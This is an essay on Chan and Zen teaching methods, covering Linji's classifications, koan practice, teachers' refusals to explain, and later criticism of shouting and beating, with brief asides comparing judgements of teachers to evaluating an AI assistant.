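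Linji himself gave no such examples, and when a monk asked about each procedure, he replied with images. For taking away the person, he described the spring sun covering the earth with brocade and a child whose long hair is white as silk. The landscape is there, but a white-haired child cannot exist. For taking away the scene, he described a sovereign whose commands are obeyed everywhere and a general who has settled the dust of battle beyond the frontier. The people remain, but the disturbance around them is gone. For taking away both, two northern districts are cut off and send no news. For taking away neither, the king goes up into his jewelled palace and old peasants sing.

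Fengxue Yanzhao (896–973), a later master in Linji's line, understood the procedures as medicine. When his teacher asked him what they were for, he said that students who get free of ordinary feelings tend to fall into pious interpretations, which is a serious illness. The old masters, he said, felt sorry for these students and gave them teachings that work like one wedge driving out another. His teacher then asked him the four questions, and Fengxue answered with his own verses instead of Linji's.

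The procedures may never have been meant as a general method. In the *Transmission of the Lamp* of 1004, the four questions belong to the biography of Zhuozhou Zhiyi, one of Linji's students. Zhiyi asks them himself, Linji's opening announcement is missing, and Zhiyi awakens at the last answer. In that version, the verses were one man's treatment, and somebody later presented them as a system. A neighbouring scheme of three statements, three mysteries and three essentials has a similar problem. *The Zen Theory of Language* (Kim, 2015) points out that one early collection assigns a sermon on it to Fengxue rather than Linji, and that later masters interpreted the scheme in different ways.

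Linji's four procedures also don't match his sorting of students by capacity. He names no kind of student who should lose the person, whether or not the student keeps the scene. A teacher who knew both passages would still have to decide for himself how to treat each monk.

### Guest and host

Linji assumes in both schemes that the teacher sees clearly, but he doesn't assume this in his scheme of guest and host. The host is usually the teacher, who receives the student as a guest. According to the glosses in the Numata Center translation, either of them may be genuine or false, which makes four kinds of meeting. The names are a little confusing because Linji also uses "host" for anyone who sees clearly and "guest" for anyone who doesn't, whether teacher or student.

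When a genuine student meets a false teacher, the student shouts and holds out what Linji calls a sticky tray. The teacher doesn't notice that it is a trap, so he grabs it and performs all sorts of antics with it. When the student shouts again, he still won't let go. Linji says that in this case it is the teacher who has a disease no doctor can cure.

When a genuine teacher meets a confused student, the teacher offers nothing and takes away each question as the student asks it, while the student clings desperately to his questions.

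If both teacher and student are genuine, the student may arrive in a state of purity. The teacher recognises it as one more state and throws it into a pit. "What an excellent teacher!" the student says. The teacher tells him he can't tell good from bad, and the student bows deeply. If both are false, the student arrives in chains and a wooden collar, the teacher fastens more chains on him, and the student is delighted.

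Someone watching an interview could use these examples to ask which of the two put something forward, whether the other became attached to it, and who was able to let go. He would also learn to distrust a student's pleasure, since the delighted student is the worst off, and a student who fights his teacher may have found a good one. Linji said he gave the examples so that his listeners could recognise frauds. He therefore expected students to judge their teachers, which is a check on a teacher's authority.

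A student may keep asking a question because he is confused, or because the question is sensible and the teacher can't answer it. From outside, the two interviews would look much the same. To tell them apart, an observer would need the kind of insight that the interview was supposed to test.

In another passage Linji gives a sign that is easier to check. He says some blind teachers explain awakening to anyone who asks, and when a student rebukes them for it, they beat him and complain that he has no manners. Others repeat famous stories at random and lose their temper when the student doesn't understand. Linji thus accepted that a Chan teacher could beat a student for a bad reason, and the sign he gives is that the teacher has just been contradicted and is angry.

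### Teaching without blows

One of the best-known awakenings under Mazu, who has a reputation for rough methods, came about through conversation. *Master Questions, Student Questions, and Genuine Questions* (Dickman, 2020) quotes it in full. When Dazhu Huihai first comes to see Mazu, Mazu asks where he has come from and why. Dazhu says he has come to seek the Buddha's teaching. Mazu asks why he has left home and gone wandering without looking at his own treasure. Saying that he has nothing here, Mazu asks what teaching Dazhu could be looking for. Dazhu bows and asks what his own treasure is. Mazu answers that it is what is asking the question right now. He says that it lacks nothing and that Dazhu is free to use it, and asks why he looks outside. Dazhu awakens, thanks Mazu, and stays to serve him for six years.

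Mazu refuses Dazhu's request and tells him that his whole journey rests on a mistake. This is a considerable challenge, but not a harsh one, and when Dazhu still doesn't understand, Mazu answers his question. Linji later made much the same point with blows as well as sermons. This gentle exchange may be one of Mazu's better-attested successes. Dickman notes that the historian Jinhua Jia considers the dialogue probably authentic, partly because of its connections with a treatise by Dazhu.

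Mazu also changed what he told people. His most famous saying was "This mind is Buddha." In his record of sayings, a monk asks why he teaches this, and Mazu says it is to stop small children crying. The monk asks what he says once they have stopped, and Mazu answers, "Not mind, not Buddha." To a person in neither condition, he would say that it is not a thing. Wumen later made separate koans of "This mind is Buddha" and "Not mind, not Buddha", and a reader who sees only one might take it for Mazu's doctrine. In the conversation with the monk, Mazu moves from one to the other as the student's condition changes, without hitting anyone. Chan literature is seldom this explicit about matching a teaching to a student's condition.

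Mazu's student Damei Fachang awakened when Mazu told him that this mind is Buddha, and went to live on Damei, or Big Plum Mountain. Mazu later sent a monk to tell him that the teaching was now "not mind, not Buddha". Damei said that the old man would never stop confusing people, and that he would stay with "this mind is Buddha". When Mazu heard this, he approved, saying that the plum was ripe.

Unlike most teachers in these stories, Mazu checked on a former student after some time had passed, and he used a test the student could have failed. If Damei had dropped his old phrase for the new one, he would have shown that he had only borrowed the first. But Mazu was still the only judge of the result.

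### Skill without a rule

The philosopher Peter Hershock would not expect teachers to have followed a procedure. His *Chan Buddhism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the great achievement of Chan practice as unwavering attentiveness together with "responsive virtuosity", and quotes Mazu on a harmony of body and mind that extends to "benefiting what cannot be benefited". On this account, an awakened teacher can respond well to whatever turns up, and a student's ignorance is a kind of paralysis in dealing with others. A teacher who stopped to consult a scheme would already have lost touch with the student. Dickman, drawing on Hershock's book on Chan, compares the exchanges between teacher and student to improvised jazz.

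Linji's description of how he receives visitors fits this account better than his classifications do. He says that when a student comes seeking, he goes out to look at him and puts on various robes, meaning words and ideas. The student seizes on the robe and starts discussing its colour. Linji takes it off and appears in a state of purity, and the student is full of delight and longing. Then Linji casts off everything, and the student runs about in confusion, crying that the master has no robe. Linji asks whether the student knows the person who wears the robes, and the student suddenly turns his head and recognises him. Linji changes what he does after each reaction, much as he could use his shout as a probe, and he doesn't leave the student confused.

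Some of the skillful answers in the texts look formulaic. Dickman uses Shitou, another eighth-century master, to illustrate a teacher's ability to answer without hesitating. When a monk asks how to become free, Shitou asks who has ever tied him up. When the monk asks about the Pure Land, Shitou asks who has ever defiled him, and when the monk asks about nirvana, Shitou asks who has ever subjected him to birth and death. These answers are probably good for the monk, but all three have the same form, and a clever novice could quickly learn to produce more of them.

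Hershock's view answers the objection that a skill with no written procedure must be imaginary. Experienced doctors notice things they can't put into words, and jazz players don't follow a rule for when to come in. But others can check these skills, because they can see whether patients get better and other musicians can hear a wrong note. Readers of Chan literature have much more trouble recognizing a master's mistake. Dickman, following the scholar Griffith Foulk, argues that the conventions of the genre make readers take whatever a master says or does as an expression of awakening. The same words would seem odd or trivial coming from anyone else. In these texts, the master always evaluates the student, however insightful the student is.

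### What would a wrong choice look like?

The usual evidence that a treatment suited a student is that he awakened. Linji called Huangbo's blows grandmotherly kindness only after he came back from Dayu. If he had given up and left after the third blow, the same blows would have been part of a story about a monk of poor capacity. A teacher can never discover that he made a mistake if he takes every awakening as proof that he read the student correctly and blames every failure on the student's lack of faith or ability.

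Linji sometimes blamed students when his treatment failed. In his sermons he complains that students come intending to trap him with difficult questions, but when he shows them the activity of his whole body, they stare blankly and can't move their mouths. He comments that asses can't bear being trampled by a dragon-elephant. Yet in the passage where he sorts students, he acts with his whole body in response to a man of extraordinary understanding. By his own scheme, he had given the strongest treatment to people who were not ready for it.

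Linji also lists the masters whose teaching he has inherited. He says that none of Mazu's three to five hundred students understood what Mazu meant, that Danxia reviled every student who came to him, and that everyone who came before Shigong was struck with fear. The claim about Mazu can't be literally true, since Linji's own line descends from him. Linji means all this as praise, but accounts of baffled, reviled and frightened students don't show that the teaching helped them.

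One way to look for replies that didn't fit the student is to compare students who asked the same thing. Three people ask Linji what Bodhidharma meant by coming from the West. Linji hits Longya with a backrest. The master Zhaozhou asks while Linji is washing his feet, and Linji replies that he happens to be washing his feet. Linji tells an unnamed questioner that if Bodhidharma had had a purpose, he couldn't have saved even himself, then takes two more questions and explains that the trouble is a mind that keeps running after things. If Linji chose these replies to fit the three men, the men must have differed in some way. Zhaozhou was an accomplished master, which may explain the reply he got. But the editors recorded nothing about the unnamed questioner that would explain why Linji patiently answered him and hit Longya. They also didn't report that any of the three awakened.

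Teachers also dismissed questioners. A lecturer on the scriptures asks Linji whether they don't make buddha-nature clear. Linji replies that the wild weeds have never been chopped down. The lecturer asks how the Buddha could deceive people, and Linji asks him where the Buddha is. The lecturer can't answer. Linji accuses the lecturer of trying to deceive him in front of an important official and tells him to go away, because he is keeping others from asking their questions. A defender could say that Linji was taking away the man's dependence on scripture and that the effect came later, but the lecturer may just as well have gone home humiliated, with a lower opinion of Chan and his view of the scriptures unchanged.

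Linji could also send someone away kindly. He once spread his arms wide as a monk approached, and the monk said nothing. Linji asked whether he understood, and the monk said no. Linji didn't hit him for his honesty. He remarked that this one couldn't be broken open and offered him a couple of coins, presumably for the road. He seems to have decided that he could do nothing for the monk just then.

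Experts on the stories did not always agree about them. Huangbo asks the monk in charge of cooking rice how much the monks eat in a day, and whether that isn't too much. The cook says he is afraid it isn't enough, and Huangbo hits him. The cook tells Linji, who goes to test Huangbo. Linji asks him for a better answer on the cook's behalf, and slaps him when he gives one. Guishan and Yangshan later discuss the case. Guishan says that only someone with a child understands a father's love. Yangshan disagrees and says it is more like letting in a thief who ruins the house. They are talking mainly about Huangbo and Linji, and neither asks whether the blow helped the cook. The cook had given a sensible answer about rice, but Huangbo and Linji conclude only that he didn't understand.

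To test whether teachers could really read capacity, someone would have had to record their judgements before the treatment and learn afterwards how each student got on. A developer would have to do the same with an AI assistant that guessed at its users' states. It would also help if someone other than the teacher assessed the student. The stories contain parts of such a test. Mazu checked on Damei, and Dayu examined a student whom Huangbo had beaten. Before Linji leaves the mountain, the head monk even predicts to Huangbo that this young man is sure to become a great tree and give shade to the people of the world, but the editors who wrote that down already knew what had become of Linji.

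## Why did teachers refuse to explain, and what does a koan do with frustration?

Chan teachers could frustrate students by refusing to answer their questions, as well as by shouting at them or hitting them. In the most famous story of such a refusal, the teacher won't answer because of what he expects the student to think of him later.

### Xiangyan and the piece of tile

Terebess Online's *香嚴智閑 Xiangyan Zhixian (?-898)* collects several English versions of the story, which agree on the main points. Xiangyan was a clever, well-read monk who had studied under Baizhang without awakening. After Baizhang died, he went to Guishan, the master whose comments on Linji appear in Linji's record. Guishan said he had heard that Xiangyan could give ten replies to any question, but he asked instead for a single sentence about who Xiangyan was before he was born.

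Xiangyan tried a few replies, and Guishan rejected them. Xiangyan then searched all his books, found nothing he could use, and said that a picture of a cake can't satisfy hunger. When he begged Guishan to tell him, Guishan answered, in Charles Luk's translation, "If I tell you about it now, you will curse me afterwards." Guishan added that whatever he said would always be his own and would never concern Xiangyan. Xiangyan burned his books, swore off the study of Buddhism for the rest of his life, and left in tears.

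He settled near the tomb of a famous teacher. One day, as he was clearing the ground, a piece of tile struck a bamboo, and he awakened at the sound. He washed, lit incense and bowed towards Guishan's distant monastery. He said Guishan had been kinder to him than his parents, because if Guishan had explained the matter back then, this could never have happened.

Guishan argued that an explanation would have given Xiangyan only Guishan's understanding. *Teaching and Learning in the Rinzai Zen Monastery* (Hori, 1994) makes a similar point with an accountant who tells a client that his tax for the year is $5,231. The client has the right number but doesn't know why it is right. However, an accountant can also show the calculation, and a patient client can follow it. Guishan's refusal makes sense only if there was no calculation to show. Huangbo held that there was none, and compared awakening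 to drinking water, since only the person who drinks knows whether the water is cold or warm.

Guishan may also have had a reason specific to Xiangyan, who had ten replies to every question and would probably have written down Guishan's answer as one more. But Dazhu had awakened when Mazu answered him plainly, so Chan teachers didn't always think it was useless to tell a student the answer.

On the day Xiangyan left, he would hardly have recommended Guishan as a teacher, but years later he ranked him above his parents. Users' opinions of an AI assistant could change in the same way, so its training would depend on whether developers collected ratings immediately or much later. The later opinion isn't necessarily right, though. Xiangyan couldn't know what would have happened if Guishan had explained, and Guishan's prediction that Xiangyan would later curse him for explaining was never tested.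 Xiangyan also awakened by accident, years after he left and when he had stopped trying, so it is hard to say how much Guishan's refusal contributed.

### Two harder refusals

Guishan gave Xiangyan a reason for refusing him, but the ninth-century master Daowu gave his student Jianyuan none. In the *Blue Cliff Record*, a Song dynasty koan collection, the two go to a house to offer condolences. Jianyuan knocks on the coffin and asks, "Alive or dead?" Daowu says he won't say alive and he won't say dead. Jianyuan asks why not, and Daowu repeats that he won't say. On the way home, Jianyuan threatens to hit him unless he answers. Daowu tells him to hit if he likes but still won't say, and Jianyuan hits him.

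After Daowu died, Jianyuan told the story to Shishuang, another of Daowu's students, and asked him the same question. Shishuang gave the same answers, and this time Jianyuan awakened.

A Buddhist could explain the refusal by saying that answering "alive" or "dead" would have confirmed the mistaken belief that there is a fixed person who is first alive and then dead. But Daowu could have said that himself, and a student upset enough to hit his teacher seems to deserve at least that much. Since Shishuang used the same words, the change must have been in Jianyuan or his situation. Perhaps he could understand the answer only once the question was about Daowu. Daowu didn't live to see the result, so he never had evidence of whether he was right to refuse.

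Bodhidharma's treatment of his student Huike is harder to defend. In the *Transmission of the Lamp*, Huike comes to him for teaching, but Bodhidharma sits facing a wall and ignores him. Huike stands outside through a night of snow, and by morning it is above his knees. When Bodhidharma finally asks what he wants, Huike asks for the teaching, and Bodhidharma tells him that someone with so little virtue and wisdom should not hope for it. Huike cuts off his left arm and lays it in front of Bodhidharma, who then accepts him as a student.

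The story is very probably a legend. Daoxuan, a seventh-century historian of monks, reported that bandits had cut off Huike's arm. Later writers had Huike cut it off himself to prove his sincerity, so they evidently thought a teacher could rightly wait for such proof. But a teacher who measures sincerity by what a student will suffer encourages the student to suffer more, and the story doesn't mention Huike learning anything from his injury.

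The lesson comes afterwards and is gentle, and Bodhidharma could have given it on the first evening, before it snowed. Huike says that his mind is not at peace and asks Bodhidharma to pacify it. Bodhidharma tells him to bring out his mind. Huike says he has looked for it and can't find it, and Bodhidharma replies that he has finished pacifying it. Bodhidharma still explains nothing, but he gives Huike something to look for and responds to his answer.

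### Never tell too plainly

Chan Buddhists called this reticence *bushuopo*, which the Chinese historian Hu Shi translated as "never tell too plainly". Wang (2000), in *The Pragmatics of 'Never Tell Too Plainly'*, takes up Hu's discussion, including a remark Hu used as an example. Dongshan Liangjie (807–869), who is not the Dongshan who gave the answer about three pounds of hemp, said that he esteemed his late teacher only for not having explained everything to him, not for his virtue or doctrine.

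Hu thought this reticence was a method of education, meant to make the student find things out through his own effort and experience. D. T. Suzuki, the Japanese writer who did most to make Zen known in the West, thought it followed from the nature of awakening, which nobody can convey to anyone else. If Hu is right, the teacher has something he could say, and we can ask whether the student would do better if he said it. If Suzuki is right, the teacher isn't withholding anything, and the student is frustrated because he expects help that nobody can give. Suzuki's view suited his audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of those who first promoted Chan and Zen around the world presented the traditions' apparent anti-rationality as an antidote to heartless scientism.

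Wang accepts Suzuki's point that the reticence is more than a classroom technique, but he thinks Suzuki paid too little attention to how masters adapted their words to different people. In what Wang calls direct communication, a speaker transfers a message with a settled meaning to a listener. In indirect communication, the speaker says something that the listener must make sense of in his own life, and its value lies in what the listener then does. Linji told his students that he didn't have a particle of teaching to give them. Wang thinks he meant this literally, because a teacher can't hand over a change that the student makes in himself.

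Wang describes several ways of speaking that serve this purpose. A master may repeat the question, as when a student asks what the Buddha's teaching is and the master answers, "The Buddha's teaching." The master withholds a definition without giving the student a denial to hold on to instead. A master may also answer with an image. When a monk asked Zhaozhou what Bodhidharma meant by coming from the West, he said, "The cypress tree in the yard." A student objected that Zhaozhou was using his surroundings to show something, and Zhaozhou denied it. At other times he answered the same question with the legs of a bed and with moss growing on one's front teeth, so nobody could turn all his answers into a doctrine about trees.

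Baizhang distinguished "dead words", which settle on one side of a pair of opposites, from "living words", which leave the listener no side to settle on. He counted "this mind is Buddha" among the dead and "neither mind nor Buddha" among the living. However, Mazu praised Damei for keeping to the "dead" phrase. Apparently, whether words were dead depended partly on how a student used them. Wang himself warns against turning teachers' refusal to explain into a rule. If every teacher had to follow it, he writes, a great master might spit at it and speak plainly.

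Wang is less convincing when he says that Chan communication has no hierarchy of speaker and listener. In his example, Damei was free to disagree with Mazu, but Mazu was still his judge. A master may have no message to transmit and still have the power to decide who has understood. That power matters a great deal in koan practice, where the student must bring his answer to the master for approval.

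### From a story to an exercise

The Chinese word for koan, *gong'an*, means a public case, like one recorded in a magistrate's court. Whitfield, in *Records of the Transmission of the Lamp*, calls the *Transmission* the source book for most of the koan collections. The *Blue Cliff Record* began with Xuedou (980–1052), who chose a hundred cases and wrote a verse on each. Yuanwu (1063–1135) later added introductions and commentary.

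Baffling replies took on a different purpose once the exchanges became set cases. A koan is a reply that a master once gave to somebody else, and teachers now set it for hundreds of people. They can adapt the teaching to each student only through how they respond to what the student brings them.

Yuanwu's student Dahui (1089–1163) gave the exercise its best-known form. Because a reader can admire the commentary on a koan for years without being troubled by it, Dahui told students to drop the story and keep only its critical phrase, the short core that resists interpretation. He taught the method to monks and, by letter, to busy officials, whom he advised to hold the phrase in mind while they worked.

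Dahui's favourite phrase came from Zhaozhou. A monk asks whether a dog has buddha-nature, and Zhaozhou says, "No" (Chinese *wu*, Japanese *mu*). The answer contradicted the doctrine, known to any educated monk, that all living beings have buddha-nature. In another version Zhaozhou tells a second monk that the dog does have it, so the "No" wasn't a new doctrine either. Dahui's instructions were mostly prohibitions. The student must not take the word as the opposite of "yes", reason about it, look for support in the scriptures, or sit and wait for awakening. Dahui said the right moment to press on was when the phrase had lost all its flavour and the student felt stifled and had nothing to grasp.

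Dahui told students that their frustration was a sign of progress, and gave them something to do with it. An ordinary student would otherwise have taken the feeling as a sign that he was failing.

Wumen put Zhaozhou's "no" first in *Wumen's Gate* and explained how to work on it. The student should turn his whole body, with its 360 bones and 84,000 pores, into one mass of doubt, and keep raising the word day and night. He must not understand it as nothingness, or as "has" or "has not". Wumen says the word will be like a red-hot iron ball that the student has swallowed and can't vomit up. If he goes on, he will gradually lose the knowledge he has relied on, and the difference between inside and outside will disappear. He will be like a mute who has had a dream and knows it but can't tell anyone. Then the doubt will suddenly break open. By the traditional account, Wumen himself worked on the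 word for six years and awakened when he heard the meal drum.

"Doubt" here means uncertainty, not disbelief. Chan teachers call it great doubt when one question has absorbed everything else a person is unsure of, and he can neither answer it nor put it down. Dahui taught that all a person's doubts are really one doubt, and that when the doubt about the phrase breaks, the others break with it. This explains why a teacher would refuse to give hints, which would make the student more comfortable but leave him with a smaller question.

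### Inside the interview

Hori taught logic at a university before he became a monk. From 1977 to 1990 he lived and trained in monasteries and training halls of Rinzai Zen, the Japanese continuation of Linji's line. His account of koan practice is unusually useful because he describes the daily procedure as well as the purpose of the practice.

The master, or roshi, gives a new monk either Zhaozhou's "no" or the eighteenth-century teacher Hakuin's question about the sound of one hand, with no hint about how to answer. The monk repeats the koan to himself in meditation until it comes to mind whenever nothing else holds his attention, including as he falls asleep and when he wakes up. He usually meets the roshi alone twice a day to present a response, and up to five times a day during retreats. He soon runs out of ideas, but the roshi keeps rejecting his answers and demanding another. The roshi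 may jeer, stare at him stonily, or pretend to be astonished that anyone could be so stupid.

At first the monk expects the answer to appear in his mind like an object under a spotlight. When it doesn't, he doubts the practice and then himself. Hori says he may become depressed and later panic. At the extreme of this doubt, the monk realises that his struggle with the koan is the koan at work in him, and that the koan has become part of the spotlight. Hori says this realisation is the response to the koan. He adds that monks regularly begin to pass their first koan within about six months of arriving.

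So the monk's frustration makes him try harder, and in the end it is also what he has to look at. If a teacher explained this on the first day, the monk would have a correct description of a state he wasn't in. He can't pass the koan by reading Hori's description, which is perhaps the best argument for Guishan's refusal to explain. But the explanation wouldn't necessarily harm him, and Hori evidently thought it worth publishing.

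Guishan also let Xiangyan leave and had no further part in his search, whereas a Rinzai monk has another interview within hours and is surrounded by people who have been through the same thing. He knows that the roshi has accepted other people's answers. The rejections are still unpleasant, but these facts make him less likely to conclude, as Linji did, that he is unfit for the training.

### Nobody trains the cook

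Monasteries withhold instruction in ordinary jobs too, which Hori calls "teaching without teaching". Twice a year the monks change offices. A senior monk announces the new officers at seven in the evening, and they take over at eleven the next morning without a handover. The new cook has to make meals for twenty monks over a wood fire, using food from the garden and donations. If the soup is too salty or he rings the gong incorrectly, a senior monk scolds him in front of everyone. If he makes too much food, he has to eat the leftovers.

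Under this pressure, the cook works things out for himself. A beginner boils the noodles, washes the cauldron, and then boils the spinach. After a while he realises he can save twenty minutes by cooking the spinach in the hot noodle water. Hori says the monastery prescribes exactly what a monk must do but tells him very little about how or why, so he has to be inventive to follow the tradition.

Hori reports two arguments that roshis make for this method. The first is that a monk who has learned without instruction can do so again in his next job. The second is that he knows why his way of working is right, because he has tried other ways and failed. Hori supports the first by observing that monks between offices watch the cook closely and ask him what he does at half past seven in the morning, in case they have his job next. So the monastery withholds only information that monks haven't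 asked for, which is a much milder refusal than Daowu's.

Teachers refused to explain in order to make the student want to learn. Hori quotes Confucius, who said that he showed a student one corner of a subject and did not continue the lesson if the student couldn't come back with the other three. An American friend of Hori's found the same attitude in her teacher of nō, a form of Japanese theatre. When she went through the steps mechanically, he said "Fine, fine," because he had given up on her for the day. When she put effort into her dancing, he was suddenly full of criticism.

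Hori argues that the treatment of the cook isn't hazing, because hazing stops once the newcomer belongs to the group, whereas the monks go on correcting one another for years. This shows that the custom has some other function, but not that it works better than teaching the cook directly. Hori has no comparison with a monastery that trained its cooks. He acknowledges that he writes as a practitioner and that there is no statistical evidence for his generalisations.

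Hori also describes how the monks made the strictness bearable. Late at night, some met behind the woodshed, where they had hidden a bottle of whisky in the stacked firewood, and others climbed the wall to visit the public bath and eat noodles. He regards this hidden life as a necessary part of the training, because few people can live entirely under harsh discipline. Copying only the interviews and the scolding would therefore leave out much of the system.

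Hori's own gratitude complicates the lesson of Xiangyan's. In his second year, Hori failed to pass his koan during the most intense retreat of the year. Junior monks had to announce the result after every interview, so everybody knew. The monk in charge of the meditation hall hit him with a stick, as encouragement, more often each day. Hori had counted over five hundred hits by the fourth day, and thinks the total for the week was well over a thousand. At the end, the monk showed Hori a blister he had got from using the stick. They laughed, and Hori thanked him. The monks call such treatment "Zen kindness", and Hori looks back on his early training with great gratitude.

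Xiangyan thanked Guishan because he had awakened. Hori thanked the man with the blister at the end of a week in which he had failed every time, so his thanks can't have been for success with the koan. He may well have benefited in some other way, and he had entered the monastery expecting to be hit. People may also be grateful for an ordeal because they shared it with others, or because everyone around them regards it as a gift. So a student's later gratitude doesn't prove that the treatment helped, though it is better evidence than his anger on the day.

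### Could a monk just learn the answers?

Hori reports that a book of set answers to koans exists in both Japanese and English. Some critics have concluded that the interviews are a ritual in which the monk recites a line and the roshi approves it, or supplies it if the monk is slow. If these critics are right, the months of frustration are also just for show.

Chan teachers had this worry long before the book appeared. According to an old story, Dahui became suspicious of students who gave brilliant answers in their interviews. When he pressed them, they admitted that they had memorised lines from the *Blue Cliff Record*, his own teacher's book, so he burned it. Similarly, after Xiangyan's awakening, he sent Guishan a verse, and Guishan declared at once that Xiangyan had got through. Yangshan thought a well-read man could have written it from memory, so he went to see Xiangyan and asked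 for something else. Xiangyan composed a verse saying that his poverty had been incomplete the year before, when he still had ground to hoe, and that now he didn't even have the hoe. Yangshan gave him only partial approval until he heard a third verse.

Hori's reply to the critics relies on the same kind of test. An algebra student can copy the solutions from a crib, but he will fail when asked to show how he got them. After a monk gives the right response to the koan about the sound of one hand, the roshi asks checking questions. He may tell the monk to cut the sound in two with one stroke of a sword, or ask whether he heard it from in front or from behind. Hori says a monk with real insight can answer these too, while one who only repeated a memorized response can't.

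This is a good reply to the claim that the existence of an answer book proves the practice empty, but it doesn't show that the test is reliable. The book also prints answers to many of the checking questions, and monks are practised at memorising. Hori concedes that giving the right response can degenerate into an exercise in memory. An outsider also can't check the examiner's decision. For example, a reader of the exchange between Xiangyan and Yangshan can't see why the third verse passed when the second did not.

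Zen teachers describe the right response to a koan differently. Hori says that each koan has a single response which the monastery's lineage considers correct. *The True Dharma Eye* (Dōgen and Loori, 2005) presents three hundred koans that the Japanese master Dōgen collected in the thirteenth century, with commentary by the American teacher John Daido Loori. Loori writes in his introduction that a koan has no single answer, because the teacher is looking for a state of mind that the student must show on the spot. The two accounts may be compatible, since a lineage could require a particular gesture and a roshi could still reject it from a monk who performed it without insight. But in that case the decision depends on the roshi's judgment, and the crib is not much help to the student or to a critic who wants to check the roshi's decisions.

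Heine (2013), in *On the Value of Speaking and Not Speaking*, points out that Zen has always relied heavily on poems, stories and commentaries, and that koan literature is at the heart of its textual study and its ritual. If he is right, having a script does not discredit a koan interview. The critics have assumed that anything scripted must be empty, probably because admirers of Zen promised them pure spontaneity.

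Part of the interview is theatre. By Hori's account, the roshi only pretends to be astonished at the monk's stupidity. But the monk's distress is real, and he doesn't know what will satisfy the roshi. If he had read the answers beforehand, he would be performing too, and the interview would be useless to him even if he passed.

Hori also warns against seeing a koan only as a device for producing a crisis. The full course takes more than ten years, and each koan is meant to bring out something different. Loori's teacher used about seven hundred koans. A monk's first insight may be slight, and later training deepens it and makes it intelligible to him. Advanced students spend a great deal of time researching Zen and other texts, and they write essays in Japanese and poems in classical Chinese for the roshi to approve. The Rinzai monastery therefore puts much of its study and explanation after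 the struggle, an order that psychologists have tested in classrooms under the name of productive failure. Most monks leave before the advanced stage, after months of having their answers rejected but without the years of study that were supposed to make sense of them.

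## What have Zen teachers said against harsh methods, and what harm have the methods done?

A monk whose teacher has rejected his answers for months may decide to imitate the teacher. Linji's students apparently decided to shout, and both Linji and his heir Xinghua Cunjiang (830–888) complained about the shouting.

### Shouting in the corridors

In the *Compendium of the Five Lamps*, a thirteenth-century Chan history, Linji tells his students that they are all copying his shout. He asks whether they could tell the guest from the host if one monk came out of the east hall, another came out of the west hall, and both shouted at once. If they can't, he says, they must not imitate his shout any more. In the standard *Record of Linji*, two head monks do shout at once, and Linji says that guest and host are obvious. The warning may therefore be a later writer's version, aimed at monks of the writer's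 own day.

Xinghua seems to have objected that his monks' shouts claimed an insight they didn't have. Terebess Online's *Xinghua Cunjiang* includes two translations of his rebuke. In Andy Ferguson's, Xinghua says he is always hearing shouts in the corridor and behind the hall, and tells the monks not to "blindly shout wild shouts". Even if they shouted so loudly that he stopped breathing, he would tell them, once he had his breath back, that this still wasn't it. He adds that he hasn't been handing out gems in vermilion wrappings, and asks why they are all shouting. In Thomas Kirchner's version, he says he hasn't yet scattered pearls in the purple-curtained room, which Kirchner takes to mean that he hasn't revealed his deepest understanding in the private interview.

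Xinghua went on shouting and hitting people himself. When an old monk named Minde exchanged several shouts with him, Xinghua said he would have given anyone else thirty strokes, but Minde understood the shout that is not used as a shout. Another monk also answered Xinghua shout for shout. Xinghua called him blind, hit him and drove him out of the hall. When an onlooker asked why, Xinghua answered that the monk had technique but had failed to respond when Xinghua waved a hand in front of him twice, and that a blind oaf like that would never get anywhere unless somebody hit him. Only Xinghua could say which shouts were wild, so the monks could not avoid wild shouting by following a rule.

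By the early twelfth century, a Chan master could use a shout to lecture on doctrine, although Linji's shout was supposed to take the place of lectures. In a story translated on Terebess Online's *Zen shout*, a scholar of the Huayan school, which ranked Buddhist teachings in five stages, says at a dinner party that a Chan shout is heresy unless it can pass through all five. The Chan master Jingyin Jicheng shouts and asks whether the scholar heard it. He did, so the shout exists and passes the first stage. A little later Jicheng asks whether he hears it now. He doesn't, so the shout does not exist and passes the second. Jicheng continues in this way to the fifth stage and wins the debate, which delights the emperor, who has come in disguise.

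### Rujing asks for forgiveness

Dōgen, who founded the Japanese Sōtō school of Zen, studied in China with Rujing (1163–1228) for about two and a half years. In *Shobogenzo Zuimonki*, a collection of talks that a disciple recorded between 1235 and 1237, Dōgen recalls that Rujing kept his monks awake in meditation by scolding them and slapping them with his slipper. Dōgen says the monks were all thankful for this and respected Rujing highly.

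Rujing was less comfortable with harsh methods. In a formal speech, he told the monks that he was old and should have retired to a hermitage, but that as their abbot he had a duty to break their delusions, so he sometimes used harsh language or beat them with a bamboo stick. He said he regretted having to do this and asked for their compassion and forgiveness. Dōgen says everyone wept.

Rujing defends the blows and apologises for them in the same speech. He apparently apologised because he thought that hitting the monks wronged them, even when his duty required it. In the story of Linji's awakening, by contrast, Linji wonders whether he was at fault, and no one considers whether Huangbo was wrong to hit him.

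This memory led Dōgen to set fairly strict limits. A teacher may slap or scold a disciple who needs it, but he must not use foul language, vilify him or feel hatred. An abbot must not treat the monks as his personal belongings. People without a position of authority should not point out others' faults at all. Dōgen wants teachers to correct their students with what the translation calls a parental heart. The Japanese term literally means the mind of an old woman, so the idea is much the same as Huangbo's grandmotherly kindness. Linji used the phrase to praise a beating after it had worked, but Dōgen requires teachers to have this attitude before they correct anyone.

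He also describes a gentler use of skillful means. Someone correcting another person, he says, should find a way to avoid making him angry, and speak as if talking about something else.

These limits depend heavily on the teacher's honesty, because only he knows whether he hit a monk out of hatred. Dōgen is also our only source for the monks' gratitude. He admired Rujing and became his heir, and he doesn't say whether anybody left because of the slipper.

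### Bankei uses his tongue

The Japanese Rinzai master Bankei Yōtaku (1622–1693) did without most of the traditional methods. In *A Selection from Bankei's Zen Dialogues*, a priest reminds him that Deshan had his staff and Linji his shout, and asks why he uses neither. Bankei replies that Deshan could use the staff, Linji could use the shout, and he can use his tongue. When another priest asks why he doesn't give koans, as Yuanwu and Dahui did, Bankei asks whether the teachers before those two gave them.

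In his answer about great doubt, Bankei says that a priest who lost his only robe would search for it, unable to stop even for a moment, and that this would be doubt. But people now, he says, think they must have a doubt because the ancients had one, so they cultivate an imitation, like someone searching for a thing he hasn't lost. This objection applies to Dahui's whole exercise, because the teacher supplies the question. Hori's account of monks who become depressed and later panic suggests that a supplied question can lead to real doubt. Bankei would probably still say that the monastery had caused the trouble it then relieved.

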